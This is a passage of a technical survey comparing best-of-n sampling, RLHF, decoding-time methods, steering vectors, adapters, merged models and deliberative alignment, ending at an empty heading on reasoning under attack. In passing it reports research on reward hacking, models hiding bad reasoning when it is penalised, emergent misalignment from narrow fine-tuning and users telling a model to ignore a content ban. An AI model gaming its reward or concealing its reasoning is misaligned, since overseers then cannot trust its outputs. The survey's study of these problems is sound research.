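*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n is an exact RLHF optimum, though for a different reward. That reward is the logarithm of F(y) plus a correction for repeated samples, and β is 1/(n − 1). In the example, β is 1/3 and the implied rewards, measured from the worst answer, are 0, 0.60 and 0.77. Moving from overconfidence to caution adds 0.60, while including the advice adds only 0.17. Best-of-4 favours the middle answer because the implied reward differs more between bad and good answers than between good and excellent ones.

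Sampling can also reach the RLHF optimum for the original reward. In soft best-of-n, the software draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/β). Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, give a bound on the KL divergence between the RLHF optimum and this method's outputs:

KL ≤ log( 1 + V/n )

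V is the variance of exp(reward/β) under the starting model, divided by the square of its mean. In the example with β at 1, V is about 0.94, so 100 samples bring the divergence below 0.01. The software would then give the three answers with almost exactly the probabilities in the table's second column, without any change to the weights. RLHF and best-of-4 differ in this example in the reward each one maximises, and that difference would remain if both were sampling methods.

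### Equivalence for long outputs

Ordinary best-of-n approaches the RLHF optimum for the original reward too, under stronger assumptions. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues proved this in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) for outputs of m tokens as m grows. They assume that the model is memoryless, drawing every token independently from the same distribution, and that a text's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. They also let the number of samples grow exponentially with length, as n = exp(mδ), where δ is the KL divergence allowed per token.

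The proof has three steps. First, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model is at most log n, which equals mδ, so it stays within the same limit as RLHF. Next, Yang and colleagues show that the average reward per token becomes the same for both methods. Finally, they prove that any distribution within the limit whose reward is nearly optimal must be close to the optimal distribution. This step doesn't need the assumptions about tokens. In the three-answer example, the reward for best-of-4 is about 0.04 lower than for the RLHF optimum with the same KL divergence, and the divergence between the two is only about 0.05.

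The theorem assumes a memoryless model, which would be no more likely to write "York" after "New" than after any other word, so it does not describe real language models. In October 2026, Balasundaram and Rameshwar's *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* removed this assumption. Their model lets each token depend on a fixed number of earlier tokens, and their reward is a sum of scores for neighbouring stretches of text. They also assume that the model can eventually get from any context to any other, without being locked into a fixed cycle, and that it starts from its long-run distribution of contexts. Under these conditions, best-of-n and RLHF converge as before.

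The restriction on rewards is now the more serious one. Scores for local stretches of text can penalize repetition or favor polite words, but they can't capture whether the last paragraph of a medical answer contradicts the first. A reward model that scores the whole answer might detect the contradiction.

Both theorems concern the KL divergence divided by m, so the total divergence can keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the text. The required number of samples quickly becomes impractical as the answer gets longer. With δ at 0.1, an answer of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 samples, and one of 500 tokens needs about 5 × 10²¹. The theorems therefore help explain why best-of-n competes so well with reinforcement learning, but they don't prove that best-of-16 on a page of text matches a trained model.

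There is some evidence for smaller cases. Yang and colleagues tried random distributions and rewards with more than 1,000 possible outputs, and the divergence between the two methods never exceeded 0.01 for any n up to 1,000. For a single choice among outputs, Balasundaram and Rameshwar found that the methods agree exactly when the outputs form a continuous range and the reward is a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of the output's rank. Sessa and colleagues derived a similar reward. With the same reward but a finite vocabulary of d equally likely outputs, a small gap remains, shrinking roughly as 1/d².

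### From sampling to weights and back

Since best-of-n has a known output distribution, a developer can train a model to reproduce it. The simplest way is rejection sampling, which Meta used for Llama 2. Sessa and colleagues' method, BOND, combines two measures of the distance between the trained model P and the best-of-n distribution Pₙ:

- KL(Pₙ ‖ P), which is large if the model misses answers that best-of-n would give. Minimising it amounts to fine-tuning on the winners.
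- KL(P ‖ Pₙ), which is large if the model gives answers that best-of-n would avoid. Minimising it amounts to reinforcement learning with the rank-based reward.

Minimising only the first measure can leave the model's outputs too varied, and minimising only the second can make them too uniform. In a test on summarising news articles with n = 8, training the model to minimise both brought it close to best-of-n on each.

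This training would take a lot of compute for a large n, so BOND works in rounds. Taking the better of two answers that are each already the best of two is the same as taking the best of four. The developer can therefore train the model to match best-of-2, then repeat from the resulting model. Ten perfect rounds would give best-of-1,024, though each would only need best-of-2. The finished model generates one answer per request. On Google's Gemma models, BOND achieved a better balance of reward and KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning.

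Developers can also go the other way and imitate a tuned model while decoding. Emulated fine-tuning, which Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, describe along with several related methods, starts with two versions of one model, before and after preference training. As in DPO, the ratio of their probabilities stands in for the reward. The software applies that ratio to a third model that never had the training:

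new probability ∝ P_third(token) × P_tuned(token) / P_untuned(token)

As in DExperts, the tuned and untuned models act as expert and anti-expert and can be much smaller than the model they guide. All three models have to run for every token.

Decoding-time realignment uses just the tuned and untuned versions to imitate training with a different β. The RLHF formula implies that

new probability ∝ P_untuned × ( P_tuned / P_untuned )^λ

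corresponds to dividing β by λ. With λ at 0 the result is the untuned model, and with λ at 1 it is the tuned one. In the three-answer example, a λ of 2 turns the RLHF optimum for β = 1 into the one for β = 0.5, which gives the answers with probabilities 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71. A developer can therefore try several strengths before paying for another training run. The identity is exact for whole answers, but decoding applies it token by token, which is only an approximation.

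Berdoz and colleagues use decoding to improve on the tuned model, not just to imitate it. They observe that even a model that perfectly optimizes the RLHF objective keeps some of the starting model's tendencies. In the table, when β is 1, the overconfident answer is still more likely than the plain cautious one, despite its lower reward. Their method considers only tokens that are plausible under the tuned model and picks the one whose probability rose most in training. In tests with four small models and six preference datasets, it earned a higher average reward than ordinary decoding from the DPO-trained model in all 24 combinations. Emulated fine-tuning did too, by smaller margins. Because a reward model scored the answers, the results show that decoding can extract more of what the model learned in training, but people might rate the answers differently. Berdoz and colleagues also used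 the improved answers as data for further DPO, which puts the gain from decoding back into the weights.

### Training for the sampler

If sampling changes a model's outputs, the best model to sample from may not be the one that gives the best single answers. Suppose one model's answers always get a reward of 0.6, while another's get 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first model is better for single answers, since the second averages 0.5. With best-of-4 sampling, the first still gets 0.6, but the second averages 0.94. If an attacker can ask four times and use the worst answer, the second averages only 0.06.

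Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, therefore train a model for the sampling procedure that will be used with it. They treat the procedure as a function that turns the model's output distribution into another one, an approach that *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) shares. They prove that for any such procedure, the best model is the solution of an ordinary RLHF problem with a modified reward. In general that reward is too hard to compute, so their practical method approximates it in three steps:

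1. For each training prompt, sample 100 answers from the starting model and replace an answer's reward with u, the share of these that it beats.
2. Transform u to suit the procedure. For best-of-4, they use exp(10u), which makes differences among the best answers count most. For an attacker who picks the worst of four, they use −exp(−10u), which does the same for the worst answers.
3. Train with PPO on the transformed reward.

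They compared models trained this way with models trained by BOND and other methods, applying the same sampling procedure to each. Under best-of-4, the win rate against the starting model was up to 3% higher on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation. On harmlessness, where the worst of several answers counted, it was up to 5% higher. A larger model judged the answers and agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, so the smaller gains are less certain. The experiments still show that a developer can lose performance by training a model before choosing how to sample from it.

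### Optimising an imperfect reward

Training and sampling also fail in the same way if the reward model is wrong. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but gets the highest score by mistake. A single sample returns such an answer 0.1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns one about 63% of the time. RLHF makes the same error when β is too small. If the reward model gives the bad answer 2 and every other answer 1, the optimal RLHF policy returns the bad one 0.3% of the time with β at 1, and 96% of the time with β at 0.1. Best-of-n has a built-in limit, though: it can't multiply the probability of any answer by more than n.

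Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. The standard early reference is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues sampled 512 answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems from three models, and used a general reward model to choose among them. As n rose, the score of the chosen answer kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. A developer therefore can't tell from the reward model's scores when to stop increasing n. Schweisthal and colleagues instead estimate the true benefit of each n from past answers of known quality, and use a single sample unless a larger n is reliably better.

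How much harm an imperfect reward does also depends on coverage, which measures how readily the starting model produces the answers that an ideal model would give. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, define it as the average, over the ideal model's answers, of

P_ideal(y) / P₀(y)

where P₀ is the starting model. A lower value means better coverage. If the ideal model always gives one answer and the starting model gives it 20% of the time, the value is 5. If the starting model gives it once in a thousand times, the value is 1,000, and the large n needed to find it also exposes more of the reward model's mistakes.

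Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-n can be worse than necessary even with the best choice of n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reports that they assumed the reward model was accurate on average over the starting model's answers. Huang and colleagues also proposed a more cautious rule that penalises answers the starting model rarely gives, but in their experiments well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than this rule or needed fewer samples.

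Sriraman and Block attribute this gap between theory and practice to the measure of success. Huang and colleagues measured the average true reward, but people who judge language models usually compare pairs of answers. By win rate, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. In the three-answer example, too, best-of-4 was behind on average reward but ahead on win rate. Sriraman and Block agree that too large an n leads to reward hacking, and they add a different penalty with which performance provably does not decline as n grows.

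According to Hsu and colleagues, no fixed rule is best, because the right amount of caution depends on how each prompt's scores are distributed. If high scores are rare, picking the highest is a good way to find an unusually good answer. If many answers score close to the maximum, small errors in the reward model determine which one is picked, so a rule that favours high scores less strongly is safer. Their method estimates the distribution's shape from the sampled scores and adjusts the rule for each prompt. It improved on fixed rules in tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences. A developer who trains with RLHF normally sets one β for all prompts and can't make this adjustment after training.

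### What matching outputs leave open

Systems with the same output distribution can need very different amounts of computation. When repeated answers are rare, reaching a KL divergence of D from the original model takes about exp(D + 1) samples per request. A divergence of 3 takes about 55 samples, and 10 takes about 60,000. A trained model generates one answer per request however far it has moved from the original, so only training can make large changes practical.

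Sampling methods also differ in how many answers they need to generate. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure that generates answers until one passes a threshold. If a tenth of the answers pass, it generates ten on average, with a KL divergence of 2.3 and a win rate of 95%. Best-of-n needs 26 answers for the same divergence and has a win rate of 96%.

Equal outputs don't imply equal persistence either, since a copy of the weights keeps the effect of BOND but loses that of best-of-n.

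The theorems also compare the two methods on one prompt at a time, as if training could find the optimum for each prompt separately. In practice, as Beirami and colleagues note, developers can only optimize an average over a set of training prompts. Suppose the medical assistant was trained on questions in English about adults, and a parent asks in Hindi about a child's dose. The trained assistant answers with whatever caution carries over from its training, and nothing checks the answer. A best-of-8 system scores eight drafts of the answer, but its reward model may not have been trained on such questions and could give the most dangerous draft the highest score. Two systems that match exactly on the English questions could therefore differ on this one, and a developer would have to test both to find out which is safer.

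## Steering vectors, adapters and merged models

A model trained to imitate best-of-n sampling can match its outputs, but the two methods are easy to tell apart because training changes the weights, while best-of-n draws extra samples. Steering vectors and adapters are harder to sort, because a developer can make exactly the same change either while the model runs or by saving it in the weights. Merged models are hard to sort for a different reason, which is that merging changes a model's weights without training that model.

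### Computing a steering vector

A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The simplest recipe, difference-in-means, runs the model on examples with and without a trait, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

To find a direction for brevity, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, 2026) compared activations on prompts that ask for a very brief summary with activations on prompts that draw out long answers. They recorded the activations at the last token of the user's message.

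Suppose one layer of the medical assistant has only two activations per token, where a real model has thousands. If they average (3, 1) on cautious answers and (1, 2) on overconfident ones, the steering vector v is the difference, (2, −1). During generation, the software replaces each token's activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α reduces caution. If α is 0.5, the software adds (1, −0.5) to each token's activations. The plug-and-play method of 2019 also altered activations, but it calculated a new change for every token, while v stays the same.

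The recipe relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent many concepts as directions in their activations. Glass and colleagues mention the days of the week as one exception, because models can represent them as a circle.

### Why steering can be a weight change

Many layers of a model compute Wx + b, where x is the input, W is a matrix of weights and b, the bias, is a list of weights that the layer adds to every output. Adding a steering vector to that output gives

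(Wx + b) + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

Adding a steering vector αv to a layer's output Wx + b at runtime has the same effect as changing the layer's bias from b to b + αv. If Wx is (4, 2) and b is (1, 0), the unsteered output is (5, 2). Adding αv = (1, −0.5) makes it (6, 1.5), and so does changing the bias to (2, −0.5). This holds for any input, so the two systems give every token the same probability. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes steering as a special case of updating a model's parameters.

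The identity holds only if the software adds the same αv to that layer's output at every token. In one test in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) steered only the last 100 tokens of a long prompt and the tokens generated after it. A saved bias can't do that because it is added at every token.

The layer also needs a bias, and many current models leave biases out. Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", which is true of a layer with only W. A developer can still add a bias term to the layer and store αv in it, but the software that runs the model must then support the extra term.

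A developer can save some other kinds of steering in W itself. To remove a direction d of length 1 from the activations, the software subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h − d(dᵀh)

Subtracting ddᵀh from a layer's output h = Wx removes the direction d and gives (W − ddᵀW)x, so the developer can calculate the new matrix once and save it. Changing the minus sign to a plus amplifies the direction but can't introduce a trait that is absent. *WAQS* (2026) saves a form of steering whose size and direction depend on the input. It can do this because the shift it adds is a matrix times the activations plus a constant, which is the same kind of calculation a layer already performs.

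Glass and colleagues saved an amplified brevity direction in the weights of five models. When the models were asked for brief summaries, the edit cut their average length from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. The team then trained the edited models further on general data. After supervised fine-tuning, 73% of the effect remained on average, but the three Llama models kept all of it and SOLAR lost all of it. After RLHF, the whole effect remained on average. A saved steering vector can therefore last through later training, as other trained behaviour can, but a developer has to check each model.

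### Low-rank adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in W. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes W and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product serves as the update:

Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as W.

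On the left side of the equation, the software adds the separate adapter's output to that of W. On the right side, the developer has merged the adapter into W. The outputs are identical apart from rounding. A merged adapter adds no computation to a request, but Wu, Yu and colleagues point out that merging is impractical for a service with many adapters. A company might keep one copy of the medical assistant in memory and attach one adapter for patients and another for doctors. Merging would require a full copy of the model for each group, though it would avoid the extra computation needed to switch adapters between requests.

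Adapters and steering vectors are close relatives. With a rank of 1, B is a single column u and A is a single row a, so the adapter adds

u × (a · x)

This is a fixed direction u whose strength depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes such an adapter as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. If a · x were large for questions about drug doses and near zero for questions about opening hours, the adapter would make the assistant cautious only about doses. An ordinary steering vector would add the same amount of u in both cases.

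### Merging models and transferring safety

Suppose θ₀ stands for all the weights of a model and θ₁ for its weights after fine-tuning. The difference θ₁ − θ₀ is called a task vector, and a developer can add any multiple of it to the original:

θ = θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀)

The formula gives the original model when λ is 0 and the fine-tuned model when λ is 1. A negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. Decoding-time realignment uses a similar formula to mix the two models' probabilities, but here the developer mixes their weights and then runs a single model. Adding half of the task vector may not produce half of the change in behaviour, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

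A developer can also add a task vector to a third model. To make a medical model safer, for example, they could compute

θ_new = θ_medical + λ(θ_safe − θ₀)

If a weight is 0.50 in the original model, 0.58 in the safe one and 0.44 in the medical one, then with λ = 0.5 the medical model's weight becomes 0.44 + 0.5 × (0.58 − 0.50) = 0.48. The developer repeats this for every weight, without gradient training. The models must share an architecture, so that each weight has a counterpart in the others.

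Developers want such transfers because fine-tuning a model for a specialised task can make it less safe. In tests by Wu, Li and colleagues, models fine-tuned on code gave unsafe responses to 80.2% of safety test queries, and models fine-tuned on medicine to 8.3%. An earlier method, which simply added a safety task vector, cut the rate for code to 2.0% but raised the rate for medicine to 23.3%. The vector evidently interfered with what the medical models had learned.

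EnchTable, the method that Wu, Li and colleagues propose, tries to reduce this interference in two steps. First, it extracts the safety vector from a surrogate, a separate model with the same architecture as the target, using a linear approximation of the network. For small changes τ to the weights, the output f is roughly

f(θ₀ + τ_safe + τ_medical) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f · τ_safe + ∇f · τ_medical

where ∇f describes how the output responds to each weight. In this approximation the two effects simply add up. A vector learned under it should contain safety behaviour and little else, though the real network is not linear and some interference remains. The second step therefore scales the vector, first coarsely and then finely, to limit the damage to the target's special skill.

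On medical questions, EnchTable had an unsafe rate of 0.2% and a score of 0.738 for useful answers, compared with 4.8% and 0.569 for the best earlier method. It doesn't need the target's training data, but it needs the pretrained model that the target came from and the surrogate, which someone has to train to behave safely.

### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

The largest early comparison was *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model had to work each concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. Each method learned from up to 144 examples per concept. A language model then gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero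 on any of them makes it 0. For the steering methods, *AxBench* chose the best strength on half of the test instructions and reported results on the other half.

| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | context | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | activations, through small trained matrices | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | weights | 0.676 |
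| LoRA | weights, through an adapter | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | activations, along a trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | activations, along an averaged direction | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | activations, along a direction found without labels | 0.165 |

Wu, Arora and colleagues conclude that steering is far behind prompting and fine-tuning. They count LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it acts on activations. If they counted it as steering, a steering method would rank second. Prompting also had an advantage because both models had been trained to follow instructions. Getting a model to mention a bridge on command does not make it more honest or careful, so the scores are indirect evidence about alignment.

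Later work narrowed the gap between steering vectors and prompting. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained steering vectors on pairs of answers with and without a target concept, much as DPO does. They trained each vector so that adding it would make the answer with the concept more likely, and removing its direction would make the ordinary answer more likely. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, these vectors scored 1.269, compared with 1.547 for prompting and 0.982 for LoRA trained in the same way. The vectors did better than prompts when a user told the same model to ignore a ban on some kind of content, scoring 0.734 compared with at most 0.275 for a ban in the system prompt.

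Steering with sparse autoencoders, the weakest method in the table, also improved. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled these features with users' tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. Steering with the selected features came close to *AxBench*'s LoRA results but still trailed prompting.

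Such comparisons usually vary both which part of the model changes and how the researchers found the change. Xu and colleagues separated the two by using the same training objectives for a steering vector, a LoRA adapter and a direct change to one layer's weights. The scores below are for Gemma 2 9B on ten *AxBench* concepts, and they can't be compared with those above because the selection is easier.

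| Training objective | One layer's weights | LoRA | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| The preference method of Wu, Yu and colleagues | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| Xu and colleagues' own method | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

The unmodified model scored 0.50 and a difference-in-means vector scored 1.06. Training the vector therefore mattered much more than the choice between a vector, an adapter and a weight change. The test covered only ten concepts, but it casts doubt on the idea that *AxBench* showed activations to be a poor place to intervene. With all three forms, increasing the strength made the concept appear more reliably at first, but then the effect levelled off and the answers became less coherent.

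Reinforcement learning can sometimes work as well when it trains only steering vectors as when it trains all of a model's weights. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for correct answers to mathematics problems and trained either all the weights or just one vector per layer. On school mathematics, both versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 66.0% to 87.2%. The vectors did less well on other models. Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B reached 79.9% with vectors, 85.4% with a LoRA adapter and 86.5% with full training. The team attributes the adapter's lead over the vectors to finer control over what it adds to the activations. Their working assumption is that a vector can only amplify features a model already has, so they read the successes as evidence that the models could already reason this way before the training.

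### Steering during training

Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits. Lambert explains that software can extract one from a plain-language description of the trait. A developer can use the vector to monitor the trait or to suppress it at inference. Surprisingly, the developer can also add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning to keep the model from acquiring it.

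Suppose the medical assistant's new training data contain many overconfident answers, and fitting them requires a layer's output to move from h to h + p, where p is the vector for overconfidence. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the layer produces h + p by itself. If the software adds p throughout training, the output already matches the overconfidence in the data, so the training updates do little to make the weights produce p. When the developer removes p afterwards, the layer goes back to producing h. In practice, the weights can still learn some of the trait, since it may not lie along one direction and the data may teach it in other ways.

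This is a training-time method that acts on activations. The model is not steered when it answers users, and any benefit remains in the weights. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) has the same aim. It finds internal features that become stronger when narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly misaligned, checks by steering that they cause the bad behaviour, and then repeats the fine-tuning with a penalty for strengthening them.

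Prevention is attractive because steering may repair only part of the damage. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers on other subjects from 0% to 40.7%. Two ways of steering the damaged model towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. The same steering raised the model's score on a separate honesty test above its original level, so it restored honesty without undoing everything else the fine-tuning had changed. The experiment did not include steering during training, so its results don't establish how much better prevention would have been.

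*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure for extracting persona vectors fails for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model can sometimes be used instead. Combining two traits can also weaken both.

### One family

Several research groups treat steering and weight edits as one family. Xu and colleagues write a layer's output under any of these methods as

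(W + m₁ΔW)x + (b + m₂Δb)

where m₁ and m₂ set the strength. Fine-tuning can change both W and b, LoRA changes W through the product BA, and a steering vector changes only b. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts steering vectors into edits of particular parts of the weights. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) had already connected steering vectors with edits to weight matrices, through a theory of how to condense a prompt's effect into a reusable weight update.

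Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that small changes to weights and to activations have matching effects to first order (ignoring terms that involve the square of the change). The match can fail for large changes, and even small changes to weights and activations can do different things. A block of the model takes an input x, computes F(x) and outputs x + F(x). Fine-tuning the block's last matrix can double F(x) while leaving x alone. Steering after the block acts on the sum, so it generally can't double F(x) without also doubling x.

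In their experiments, steering after every block trained 0.04% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of it on average. But the steering used small matrices that adapted the shift to each input. With one constant vector per layer, the version that the bias identity covers, the average gap was 1.7 to 4.7 points. Training adapters and steering together sometimes beat either alone.

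### Do they need a class of their own?

The four criteria give the following answers.

| Method | Do the answering model's weights change? | When does the main computation happen? | Does the effect persist in a bare copy of the weights? | Where does the method act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector added at runtime | no | before the request | no | activations |
| The same vector saved as a bias | yes | before the request | yes | weights |
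| Adapter attached to a request | no | before the request | only if the adapter is copied too | adapter |
| The same adapter merged | yes | before the request | yes | weights |
| Task vector added to a model | yes | before the request | yes | weights |
| Persona vector added during fine-tuning | yes | before the request | yes | activations and weights |

One reply is that these methods don't need a new class, because a single name covers two procedures. Adding v at runtime is an inference-time method and saving it as a bias is a training-time method, just as best-of-n and rejection sampling are classified differently although they share steps. This distinction works if "training" means any change to the weights before the model answers users, with or without gradient descent. EnchTable and a saved difference-in-means vector then count as training-time methods, although the first trains only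 a surrogate and the second requires only an average.

Under that definition, an attached adapter would be an inference-time method and a merged one a training-time method, even if they came from the same training run and gave the same answers. A developer could avoid this by counting any numbers that the software applies to every request as part of the model. A permanent adapter and a permanent steering vector would then be training-time methods, however the developer stored them. But many companies also apply the same system prompt to every request, so the definition would need an exception for text, which would sort methods by where they act.

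In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) prefer to sort adaptation methods by what they change. Fine-tuning changes weights, prompting changes the input and steering changes activations, so the paper treats steering as a third kind of adaptation. It compares the three on eight properties, including how precisely a method targets a behaviour, how much data it needs and how easily a developer can reverse it. In the paper's assessment, steering is easy to reverse, like prompting, but needs access to the model's internals.

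For a constant vector, the bias identity weakens the case for this third class, because the same change can be described as acting on activations or on weights. The class is easier to defend for steering that varies between requests or covers only some tokens, which no fixed bias can reproduce. Reversibility, the property that Ostermann and colleagues emphasise, depends partly on record-keeping. A company that has added αv to a bias can subtract it if it kept a record of αv, and one that has kept B and A can remove a merged adapter from W. A customer who receives only the finished weights can do neither, because a sum such as b + αv doesn't show which part was added.

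## Reasoning models and test-time compute

Merging an adapter moves it from one class of method to the other without changing any answer. A reasoning model combines the two classes more tightly. It writes a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before it answers. Training teaches it to reason this way, but it has to generate new reasoning for every request, so its behaviour depends on both training and computation during the request.

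Let c stand for the instructions in the system prompt, x for the user's question, r for the chain of thought and a for the answer. The probability of an answer is

P(a | c, x) = Σ P(r | c, x) × P(a | c, x, r)

with the sum running over all possible chains of thought. Suppose a parent asks the medical assistant about a dose, and the assistant notices in half of its chains of thought that the patient is a child. It answers cautiously 95% of the time when it notices and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The probability of a cautious answer is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20, or about 0.58. If longer reasoning raises the chance of noticing to 0.9, the probability of a cautious answer rises to about 0.88, with the same weights. But if the assistant had never learned to take more care over children's doses, noticing the patient's age would make no difference.

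### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models to apply written safety rules. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the safety specification for a category of request into the system prompt, and have the model respond to prompts in that category. Its chains of thought then refer to the rules.
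3. Filter the responses with a reward model that can also read the specification.
4. Remove the specification from the remaining examples and fine-tune the model on the prompts, chains of thought and answers.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

The fourth step trains the model to reason without the specification as it did with the specification in view. Leaving the filter aside, and with unlimited data, fine-tuning would minimise

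KL( P_old(r, a | specification, x) ‖ P_new(r, a | x) )

Deliberative alignment turns the effect of a system prompt into a change in the weights, much as Constitutional AI did by fine-tuning a model on its own rewritten replies. OpenAI says that in Constitutional AI and RLHF the rules only help to produce training labels, so the model has to infer them from many examples. With deliberative alignment, the model learns the text of the rules and how to apply them. Nobody has to write or label the example answers by hand.

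In the last step, the reward model scores the answers but not the reasoning. *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, says this is because penalising bad reasoning could teach the model to hide it and still act badly.

OpenAI calls deliberative alignment a "training paradigm", and its *o3-mini system card* calls it "a training approach". *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI*, an article on the news site The Decoder, also describes it as a series of training stages. But OpenAI writes that the trained model deliberates over the rules "at inference time", and someone who saw only the finished model at work could reasonably call the method inference-time alignment.

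Under the criterion used so far, deliberative alignment is a training-time method because it changes the answering model's weights. A copy of those weights keeps the learned rules and the habit of consulting them. However, the copy still has to generate the reasoning, and an operator who cuts it short may lose part of the benefit. Chain of Hindsight also depended on text at inference, but the software had to supply that text (the label "Good"), whereas a deliberatively aligned model writes its own.

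In OpenAI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1 was better at refusing harmful requests designed to get around its training and refused fewer harmless ones. That is a real improvement, since a model can easily gain on one measure by losing on the other. But o1 differed from the other models in more than its safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning the specification.

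### Supplying the rules with the request

Test-time deliberation leaves the weights fixed and gives the model the specification at inference. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026; first appeared September 2025) argue in *Reasoning over Boundaries* that this suits organisations whose rules differ or change often. A children's story service and a coding service need different limits, and training a model for each set of rules is expensive.

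Their benchmark, SpecBench, has five such applications, with about 20 rules and 300 prompts each. Some rules concern safety and others concern helpfulness, such as the format of an answer. An answer that breaks any safety rule scores 0. Any other answer scores

0.3 + 0.7 × (share of the relevant helpfulness rules it meets)

A safe answer that meets six rules out of ten therefore scores 0.72, while a flat refusal that meets none still scores 0.3.

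Zhang, Li and colleagues also propose Align3, a method that divides the model's reasoning into three stages. The model first works on the helpfulness rules, then revises its plan to respect the safety rules, and finally checks everything against the full list of rules. Align3 raised the average score of Qwen3-14B, an open model, from 51.03% to 62.92%. Every model in the study had the rules in its prompt, with or without Align3, so the gain came from how the model reasoned about them.

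GPT-4.1 scored 69.20% and GPT-5-chat 82.14%. Zhang, Li and colleagues credit GPT-5-chat's higher score largely to GPT-5's training in giving safe but useful answers. Better deliberation therefore helped Qwen3-14B but didn't make up for a weaker model. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, though other graders agreed closely with it.

Test-time deliberation lets a company change a rule without retraining the model, but every prompt has to include the specification. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) note in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that this can slow the model down, and that the model may overlook the relevant rule.

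### Three kinds of test-time method

Researchers use "test-time" for three different additions to a request, and experiments often combine them.

| Addition | Example | What it needs from training |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | raising the limit on reasoning from 100 tokens to 16,000 | a model trained to reason usefully, and knowledge of the rules unless the prompt states them |
| More samples | best-of-n | no special training for the answering model, but usually a trained model to choose among the answers |
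| Extra instructions | a specification in the system prompt | a model trained to follow instructions, though a base model can manage to some extent with examples |

In the formula above, longer reasoning changes r, and extra instructions change c. Taking more samples means drawing several pairs of r and a and keeping one. Of the three, longer reasoning depends most on special training. Software can make almost any model write more text before it answers, but a model without that training may not use the text well. Sampling doesn't strictly require special training, although developers can tune a model to the sampling procedure they plan to use.

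### Longer reasoning under attack

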